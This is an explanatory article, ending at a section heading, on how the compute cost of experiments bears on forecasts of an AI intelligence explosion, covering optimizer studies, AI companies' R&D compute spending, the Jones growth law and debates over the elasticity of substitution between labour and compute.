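# The cost of experiments in forecasts of AI progress and of an intelligence explosion

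## What experiments do in AI research and what an intelligence explosion would need

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems, each generation speeds up work on the next, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea goes back at least to 1959. It has become a practical question because AI now does much of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of approved code written by AI systems at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But AI research also needs experiments to show whether new methods work, and these take computing power, time and good judgement about what to test. How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how much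 of these resources the experiments require.

### One idea, tested at several sizes

A typical experiment tests an idea for a better way to train a language model. The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step until the model predicts text well. The optimizer is the rule for making each change. AdamW, long the usual choice, adjusts every parameter separately, while a newer optimizer, Muon, treats blocks of parameters as matrices and adjusts each block as a whole. If Muon reached the same quality with half as much text, a company could roughly halve the cost of its largest training run. To find out whether it does, a researcher trains two small models that differ only in the optimizer and compares them.

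Inventors of new optimizers have claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only its learning rate doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model. Once the team had tuned every optimizer with equal care, the best ones were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size and only about 1.1 times as fast at the largest. The ranking could also change during a run, so a researcher who stopped early to save money might have picked the wrong optimizer.

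Companies therefore test ideas on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change to the training recipe this way. The developers fit a curve, L = aC^b + c, to the baseline models, where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. A new idea has to keep working as C grows. From time to time, the developers combine many promising changes, train the next-largest model with them, and adopt the combination as the new baseline if the result passes validation against the curve's projection. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise describes improving its models' architecture and data through repeated rounds of testing.

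Most ideas tested on small models do not make it into large ones. Of the optimizers with large claimed speedups, Wen and colleagues found only one in notable real-world use for a large model: a variant of Muon, used in the Chinese model Kimi K2. Muon needed changes before it worked at scale. According to *MuonAll* (2025), another team added a standard term that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, rescaled the updates, and then trained a model of 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments).

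Small tests can also understate an idea's value. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a further refinement of Muon on very small models and found that an apparent 1.52-fold saving in computing power shrank to 1.03-fold after fair tuning. But the remaining saving grew with model size. A researcher who looked only at the smallest models would have reason to drop an idea that might matter for large ones, and nobody can tell from models this small how far the growth continues.

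A proxy experiment is a small run, a simulation or a prediction used in place of a larger run. A frontier-scale experiment is a test at or near the size of the largest current models.

### Compute, cognitive labour and algorithmic progress

"Compute" is short for computing power. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, including the runs on the ladder whose models are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, either for the public or for research inside the company. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that uses more of a fixed stock to run AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

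The other main input is cognitive labour, which is the thinking, designing and coding that people or AI systems do for research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a small study that sorted AI researchers' work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other work. Most of these tasks are cognitive labour that supports experiments. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of research work.

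Cognitive labour could become very plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and need no more compute to run than today's. Even the low end of the range is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ, but the calculation does not add any chips for experiments.

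All this work produces algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. As a simple measure, it uses the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

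### From Good's argument to a software intelligence explosion

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the process also has to repeat, with the second machine designing a third and so on, which Good left implicit.

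Repeated improvement alone does not produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or that some input other than intelligence may run short. Good's premise also covers only the design of better systems. Nobody can be sure that a design is better until someone trains the system and measures it, which takes chips and time.

Current discussion concentrates on software because better chips take years to develop and manufacture, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress that comes from AI improving AI methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against it: diminishing returns,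 limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Experiments involve at least two of these frictions, since they use compute and take time. Experts have not settled how strong the frictions are, and participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

A fast takeoff is the passage from fully automated AI research to far-superhuman AI in about a year or less. An intelligence explosion is defined by whether progress keeps accelerating, not by how long it takes, so one can happen without the other (see the numbers below).

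### The growth law

Most models of the feedback loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. Economists usually put it at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which Jones's followers call stepping on toes. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one, and is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and that cannot be repeated: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

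Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must rise equally fast. One doubling of R multiplies the top by 2^λ. The bottom rises by the same factor when A doubles λ/(1−φ) times. That ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ / (1−φ)

On a steady growth path, cumulative research effort grows at the same percentage rate as R, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

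So far R could stand for human researchers. If AI systems instead do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, then R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−(1−φ)). The exponent is positive exactly when λ exceeds 1−φ, or equivalently when r is above 1. The growth rate then rises as efficiency improves, whereas it falls if r is below 1.

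A simple example from Eth and Davidson makes this concrete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency for the first time. After that the same chips run two researchers, then four, then eight. Everything depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. If the number triples each time, r is about 0.63; if it doubles, r is 1; if it rises by half, r is about 1.71. (The example ignores duplicated work, so λ is 1.)

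| Doubling | AI researchers | r ≈ 0.63 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

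Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but in the third the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take almost 19 years in the first case, 20 months in the second and less than 8 months in the third. If the third series continued without end, it would reach infinity after 8 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

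The speed of a takeoff would depend on both r and the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Most central estimates of r for AI research are somewhat above 1, with wide uncertainty.

The law makes two questionable simplifications. First, it treats research effort as additive, so that enough mediocre researchers equal a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI because he thinks no number of first-year computer science students would match a leading researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Second, it assumes that research effort grows in step with AI efficiency. Doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the cognitive labour,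 but it doubles the research effort only if their experiments keep pace. Chan and colleagues leave compute bottlenecks out of their equation for simplicity, and Tadepalli restricts his model to the compute that runs automated researchers. A value of r above 1 in such a model therefore applies to a world in which experiments do not hold research back.

The need for experiments might not prevent an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment requires. Eth and Davidson point out that if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this doesn't help if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat the answer as depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures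 how easily one research input can replace another. The scarce input limits progress if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

### Why experiments cannot be skipped

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI development and governance, argued in 2025 that no amount of intelligence removes the need for experiments. He describes research as improving one's picture of how some part of the world works. Even a reasoner that thought at inhuman speed and knew everything humanity knows would, he argues, lack the facts that nobody has yet observed. Thinking could help it narrow down the possibilities and suggest which observation would distinguish them, but someone would still have to make that observation.

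A researcher could run experiments inside a perfect simulation, but even the knowledge used to build it had to come from earlier observation. Sourbut treats simulation and careful reasoning as parts of one continuum, in which existing knowledge guides or replaces some of the testing. AI researchers are in an unusual position because they study software, and a small model is the same kind of thing as a large one, though an imperfect guide to it.

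Sourbut breaks research output down into three factors:

- Throughput is the amount of experimenting: more runs, or faster ones.
- Modelling efficiency is how much general insight a researcher draws from each result.
- Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are. It rests on planning and on research taste, the learned ability to choose directions and experiments that yield the most information, and to read their results.

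In the optimizer study, throughput was the number of models that Wen and colleagues could train. Modelling efficiency was how much they could infer about larger models from four sizes, and exploration quality was their decision to tune AdamW properly before comparing other optimizers with it. That decision took some thought and changed the result more than any of the new optimizers did at the largest size.

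The argument shows that the number of experiments cannot fall to zero, but not how low it can go, so someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept the argument and still hold that view. Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI labour to find bugs before a run starts, design more informative tests, analyse every result in depth and stop each run once it has answered the question. All of these raise modelling efficiency or exploration quality without extra chips. However, Wen and colleagues found that rankings can change late in training, in which case stopping early gives the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments at all.

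Sourbut therefore asks forecasters to quantify the cost of experimentation. The factors he lists include iteration speed; the quality of simulation, modelling and planning; the accumulation of taste; and the cost of resources such as compute and interaction with the real world. For AI research, compute is the natural place to start, because companies' spending on experiments shows how large the cost already is, and σ determines whether extra cognitive labour can reduce it. Better simulation lets proxy experiments replace frontier-scale ones more often, so a fixed stock of chips can test more ideas.

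Iteration speed is limited by serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another and that more workers or chips cannot shorten. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for one cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Research taste determines how many experiments a discovery takes. Experiments that involve the physical world or real users add delays and expenses that better software may barely reduce.

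AI agents already run some experiments, and their results so far are early evidence of which of these quantities AI can improve. Some estimates of r and some forecasting models include these quantities and others don't, and the estimated probability of a fast takeoff changes with that choice.

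## What AI companies spend on experiments

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips. Most estimates of the cost of experiments therefore start from a spending total that leaked or appeared in a stock-market filing, and subtract the cost of the training runs that produced released models. Those runs are a small part of research spending.

### Final training runs and everything else

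Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, published the best-known estimate in October 2025. It covers OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and relies on documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference for users and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

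Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $400 million. For smaller models, such as GPT-4o, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it to dollars. The estimates for all the final runs added up to roughly $500 million, or 10% of spending on R&D compute.

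The assumption about accounting periods makes little difference. The share would be about 8% if OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, and 12.5% if it had not spread them at all. A more serious limitation is that not all of the other 90% paid for experiments. It includes test runs at various sizes and unreleased models, but also synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. Strictly experimental compute was therefore less than 90%, by an unknown amount.

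Even the whole remainder would have paid for only about eleven runs the size of GPT-4.5, so OpenAI must have tested nearly all its ideas on much smaller models. (Whitfill and Wu use a similar ratio, of research compute to training compute, when they estimate σ.)

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending before listing in Hong Kong, and had published most of their models. Denain and Wu converted the size of each final run into dollars:

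cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million hours on the assumed chips and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The analysis repeats this calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and undisclosed model sizes. It also compares each company's spending with the models the company released a quarter later, since research costs come before a release.

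| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

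Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The shares are also based on dollars spent rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

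### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The size of a company's final training runs is a poor guide to its spending on experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Leaked accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* show that OpenAI's total R&D spending, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a major supplier of OpenAI's computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

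When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that it had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, subtracted the cost of serving customers and an upper estimate for free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier.

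Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this went to final training runs. If the share was between 10% and 23%, as at the other three companies, Anthropic spent about $4.6 billion to $5.3 billion on experiments, synthetic data and internal use of Claude in six months. Spending is set to rise. One contract, for Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is twice its average monthly compute bill in the first half of the year.

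Research staff have grown quickly too, though probably more slowly than computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two to three times a year in the total staff of leading developers, and 3.3 times a year in the world's AI computing capacity. The staff figures include people who do no research.

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for compute at short notice. In a takeoff lasting less than a year, a company would therefore do most of its experiments on chips it had ordered before the takeoff began.

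### Thinking and testing draw on the same chips

Running AI systems as researchers takes chips away from experiments, and OpenAI has begun to run them much more. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new model, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running AI models that write and test software, grew 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens used by AI agents inside the company grew about 22-fold over the same period.

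A share cannot exceed 100%, so one that rose 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't give the level, so the share could have gone from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.3% to 30%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of any company's R&D spending goes to inference. OpenAI cautions that these numbers don't measure research progress on their own.

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, The Business Times reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share filing. Anthropic manages its compute as a single resource shared across all its work, and told investors that customers want more than it can supply.

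How a company should divide its chips between running experiments and running AI agents that do research depends on what limits its progress. Another agent mostly adds to the backlog of untested ideas if researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, but it may be more useful than the test run it displaces if experiments sit unanalysed or contain avoidable mistakes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers who design them. Even people who expect very rapid progress can therefore expect experiments to need several times as much compute as the AI researchers do.

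### What AI researchers expected from abundant labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour would rise 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on additional chips, so they would not reduce the compute available for experiments.

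Forethought summarised the answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast as before. The individual answers varied even more, as did the researchers' views on how helpful better experiments would be. The last two columns give the speed-up of the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Implied speed-up | No bugs in experiments | Smallest workable experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
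| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' in 3 years | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' in about 4 months; 10 years' in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | Very large |
| 5 | 3 years' in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 15–20% |

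Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a lack of compute was already holding research back, because a backlog of experiments was waiting for chips. Another could think of many likely improvements, including changes to architecture, training data and optimizers, but testing each one would take compute.

They expected labour to help small experiments most, because writing the code usually takes longer than running them. Labour helps large runs less, since researchers find most of the bugs at smaller sizes first. Some research needs little compute, and one researcher gave the examples of fine-tuning (brief extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose) and better prompts. Another expected a company to use some of its AI workers to earn money for more chips.

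Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They gave their views roughly two years before AI agents took on much of the work at these companies. Their estimates are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the scenario gives the copies free chips. But the estimates could be too low if AI researchers became more skilled than their human predecessors, since they could then get more out of each experiment than the copies would.

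### What spending shares reveal

Suppose a company obtains its research effort as cheaply as it can. If another dollar spent on chips added more research effort than another dollar spent on researchers, the company would move money from researchers to chips until both added the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

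The proof is short. Let R be research effort, X the quantity of one input and p its price. At the cheapest mix, p = μ × ∂R/∂X, where ∂R/∂X is the extra effort from one more unit and μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by X gives the spending on that input. If doubling all inputs doubles R, total spending equals μR, and dividing by it cancels μ:

share of spending = (∂R/∂X) × X / R = elasticity

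In 2024, OpenAI spent about 64% of its reported R&D spending on compute and roughly a third on staff and everything else. As a rough guide, 1% more cognitive labour would therefore have raised research effort by a third of a per cent, and 1% more experimental compute would have raised it by two thirds of a per cent. If staff grow 2.5 times a year and chips 3.3 times, weighting these rates by the spending shares implies that research effort grows about threefold a year.

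Companies don't always find the cheapest mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative, because they reflect what a company believes each input is worth. But a company that can't buy all the chips it wants would pay more than the market price for another one. Anthropic says it has consistently been short of compute, so the share it spends on experiments may understate how much they matter to it.

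Elasticities describe small changes, and Forethought's scenario is a very large one. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let L be cognitive labour and E experimental compute, both set to 1 today, and let s be labour's share of spending:

R = [s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^s × E^(1−s).) With s at one third, raising L to 900 while E stays at 1 gives very different results depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution:

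| σ | Research effort | Effect of a further 1% of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times today's | Less than 0.001% |
| 1 | 9.7 times | 0.33% |
| 2 | 114 times | 0.94% |

If research effort translated directly into speed, the five researchers' estimates would correspond to values of σ from about 0.5 to slightly above 1. The company's accounts before the change would be the same in all three cases.

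## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

Researchers can't get σ from a company's accounts, so they have tried to estimate it using evidence from factories, the history of AI research, and how AI companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their results conflict, partly because they disagree about whether labour would have to replace computing power in general or tests near the size of the largest models.

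### The CES production function

A production function gives the quantity of output that can be made from given quantities of inputs. The formula at the end of the previous section is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, so σ stays the same however scarce one input becomes.

Suppose a company loses half the chips it uses for experiments and hires researchers to make up for them. The new staff can design more informative tests and catch mistakes before a run starts. If labour and compute initially matter equally, the company needs 1.7 times as many researchers when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2. It needs twice as many when σ is 1 and 2.2 times as many when σ is 0.83, and no number of researchers is enough when σ is 0.5.

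With equal weights for cognitive labour L and experimental compute E, and with ρ written out in terms of σ, the formula is:

R = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. If E stays at today's level of 1, research effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 5/6 (about 0.83), and 512 at σ = 0.9.

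| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 56 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The bottom three rows are nearly the same for a tenfold rise in labour, so someone who had only seen changes of that size could hardly tell a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling.

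The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, with a central figure of two thirds. If labour's weight is the remaining third, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

Under the growth law, once research effort R reaches its ceiling, the growth rate falls as efficiency A improves. It returns to today's level when A has risen by a factor equal to the ceiling raised to the power r. With a ceiling of 32 and r at 1.2, that happens after a 64-fold gain in A. This assumes that better algorithms don't make experiments cheaper, which is one of the main points in dispute.

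### Davidson's reply to the compute bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that research needs experiments, so beyond some point more AI researchers cannot get more out of the same chips. As the easy ideas run out, finding new ones also takes more experiments, so progress on fixed compute would eventually slow.

Epoch AI quantified this objection using a σ of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The ceiling at that σ is about 6. If r is 1.2, growth would return to today's pace after roughly an eightfold gain, which is close to Epoch AI's conclusion.

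Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies that research could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast. He thinks AI research most likely has a σ between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make research about 30 times as fast as today.

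Some of Davidson's arguments are reasons to distrust the borrowed estimates. Economists find σ hard to measure in any industry, and the ratio of labour to capital in their data often varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labour by several orders of magnitude. Most studies also look at effects within about a year, and studies of longer periods find higher values. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a business with too many workers for its machines eventually invents a way of producing that makes better use of the workers. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work like this in days or weeks, though they would need experiments to find out whether a new way of doing research worked.

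Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI workers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces the chips entirely. He doesn't consider this feasible. The workers would run on chips and use far more computing power than the experiment they replaced.

Another argument is that factory data show only the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AIs doing research could also become smarter and think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That gain alone would slightly exceed the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate.

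Davidson also infers σ from how high he thinks the ceiling is. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which would rule out any σ under about 0.77, and he has some doubt about a ceiling below 30. He expects abundant labour to make experiments more economical, find better ideas and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has much less room for such gains. His view of the ceiling is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low one. If compute has more weight than labour, the same ceiling implies a higher σ than he thought. With labour's weight at one third, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89.

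Davidson's highest-ranked argument is that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Researchers could build better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and organise long tasks) or use a model's output to produce better training data. In the CES formula, progress stalls when any input runs short, but Davidson thinks a company needs only one route that works and would move its effort there.

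Improving one route to progress has limited benefit if the others are still needed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, each using half the total compute. Even if AI cut one process's compute use to almost nothing, total efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making finished models run faster, and less where checking takes a lot, as in designing new architectures. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the process that AI has improved less accounts for most of the compute used.

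### Chips or experiments

Davidson's most far-reaching argument starts from the fact that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Compute is then no longer a bottleneck, and r above 1 is again enough for progress to accelerate.

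A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If developers use better algorithms to build more capable models, a fixed stock of chips can run the same number of these experiments as before.

Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. Davidson also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This second argument is weaker for a single company, because its own research budget grew as well. For example, a company that spends half its training budget on 500 tests, each using a thousandth of that budget, can still run 500 tests of the same relative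 size after the budget grows a hundredfold.

Davidson tentatively concludes that a software intelligence explosion has a 10% to 40% chance of happening despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware. He expects bottlenecks to matter little early on because, he argues, values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, a thousandfold rise in labour already makes research 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1, so a year's work at the lower value takes about four months at the higher one.

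A hard ceiling of 32 would rule out the explosion he defines. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, r is 2 (a generous value), and research effort jumps to 32 times today's level on the first day. Under the growth law with λ at 1, a 100,000-fold gain would still take about 18 years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress, and from that starting rate the gain would take about nine years. The 10% to 40% must therefore come from cases where σ is extremely close to 1 or above it, or where experiments need less compute as algorithms improve.

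### Evidence from the growth of compute

The ratio of compute to labour in AI research has already risen greatly. A commenter on the online forum version of Davidson's article *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour devoted to frontier AI had grown by three or four. The commenter argued that if σ were low, labour should by now have become the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute.

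Under the CES formula, if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, their spending on compute divided by their spending on labour is proportional to (E/L)^((σ−1)/σ). On the commenter's figures, compute per unit of labour (E/L) grew by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, so at σ = 0.71 the spending ratio should have fallen 40- to 100-fold. OpenAI now spends about twice as much on compute as on the rest of its R&D. A comparable research group in 2012 would therefore have had to spend 80 to 200 times as much on compute as on the rest, which is hard to believe.

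Another commenter replied that chips had become far cheaper while wages rose, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher at any σ above zero. This is a good reason not to rely on quantities alone, but it doesn't explain why compute's share of spending stayed high. A better defence of a low σ is that new tools may have made researchers so much more productive that effective labour kept up with compute.

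Davidson accepted the argument against a low σ for compute in general, and moved further towards values above 0.83. He thought the argument was weaker against a low σ for near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has probably stayed the same or fallen somewhat, and he guessed that effective labour had grown only about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With changes this modest, extra labour could still help even if σ were 0.71. A σ that low would also explain the large compute budgets, since companies must spend more and more just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

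The first commenter offered a thought experiment that applies to both versions. A company with OpenAI's resources, but whose employees think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee, would probably progress about a tenth as fast. If so, a company whose employees all thought ten times as fast and matched OpenAI's best researchers should progress perhaps ten times as fast as OpenAI, since it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of better labour stopped at exactly the level of today's staff.

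Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, but not a decisive one. The slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas researchers at real companies ask for more chips. Labour is therefore scarcer relative to chips at the slow company, and adding labour could matter a great deal up to roughly the present level but much less beyond it.

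### When fixed compute stops an explosion

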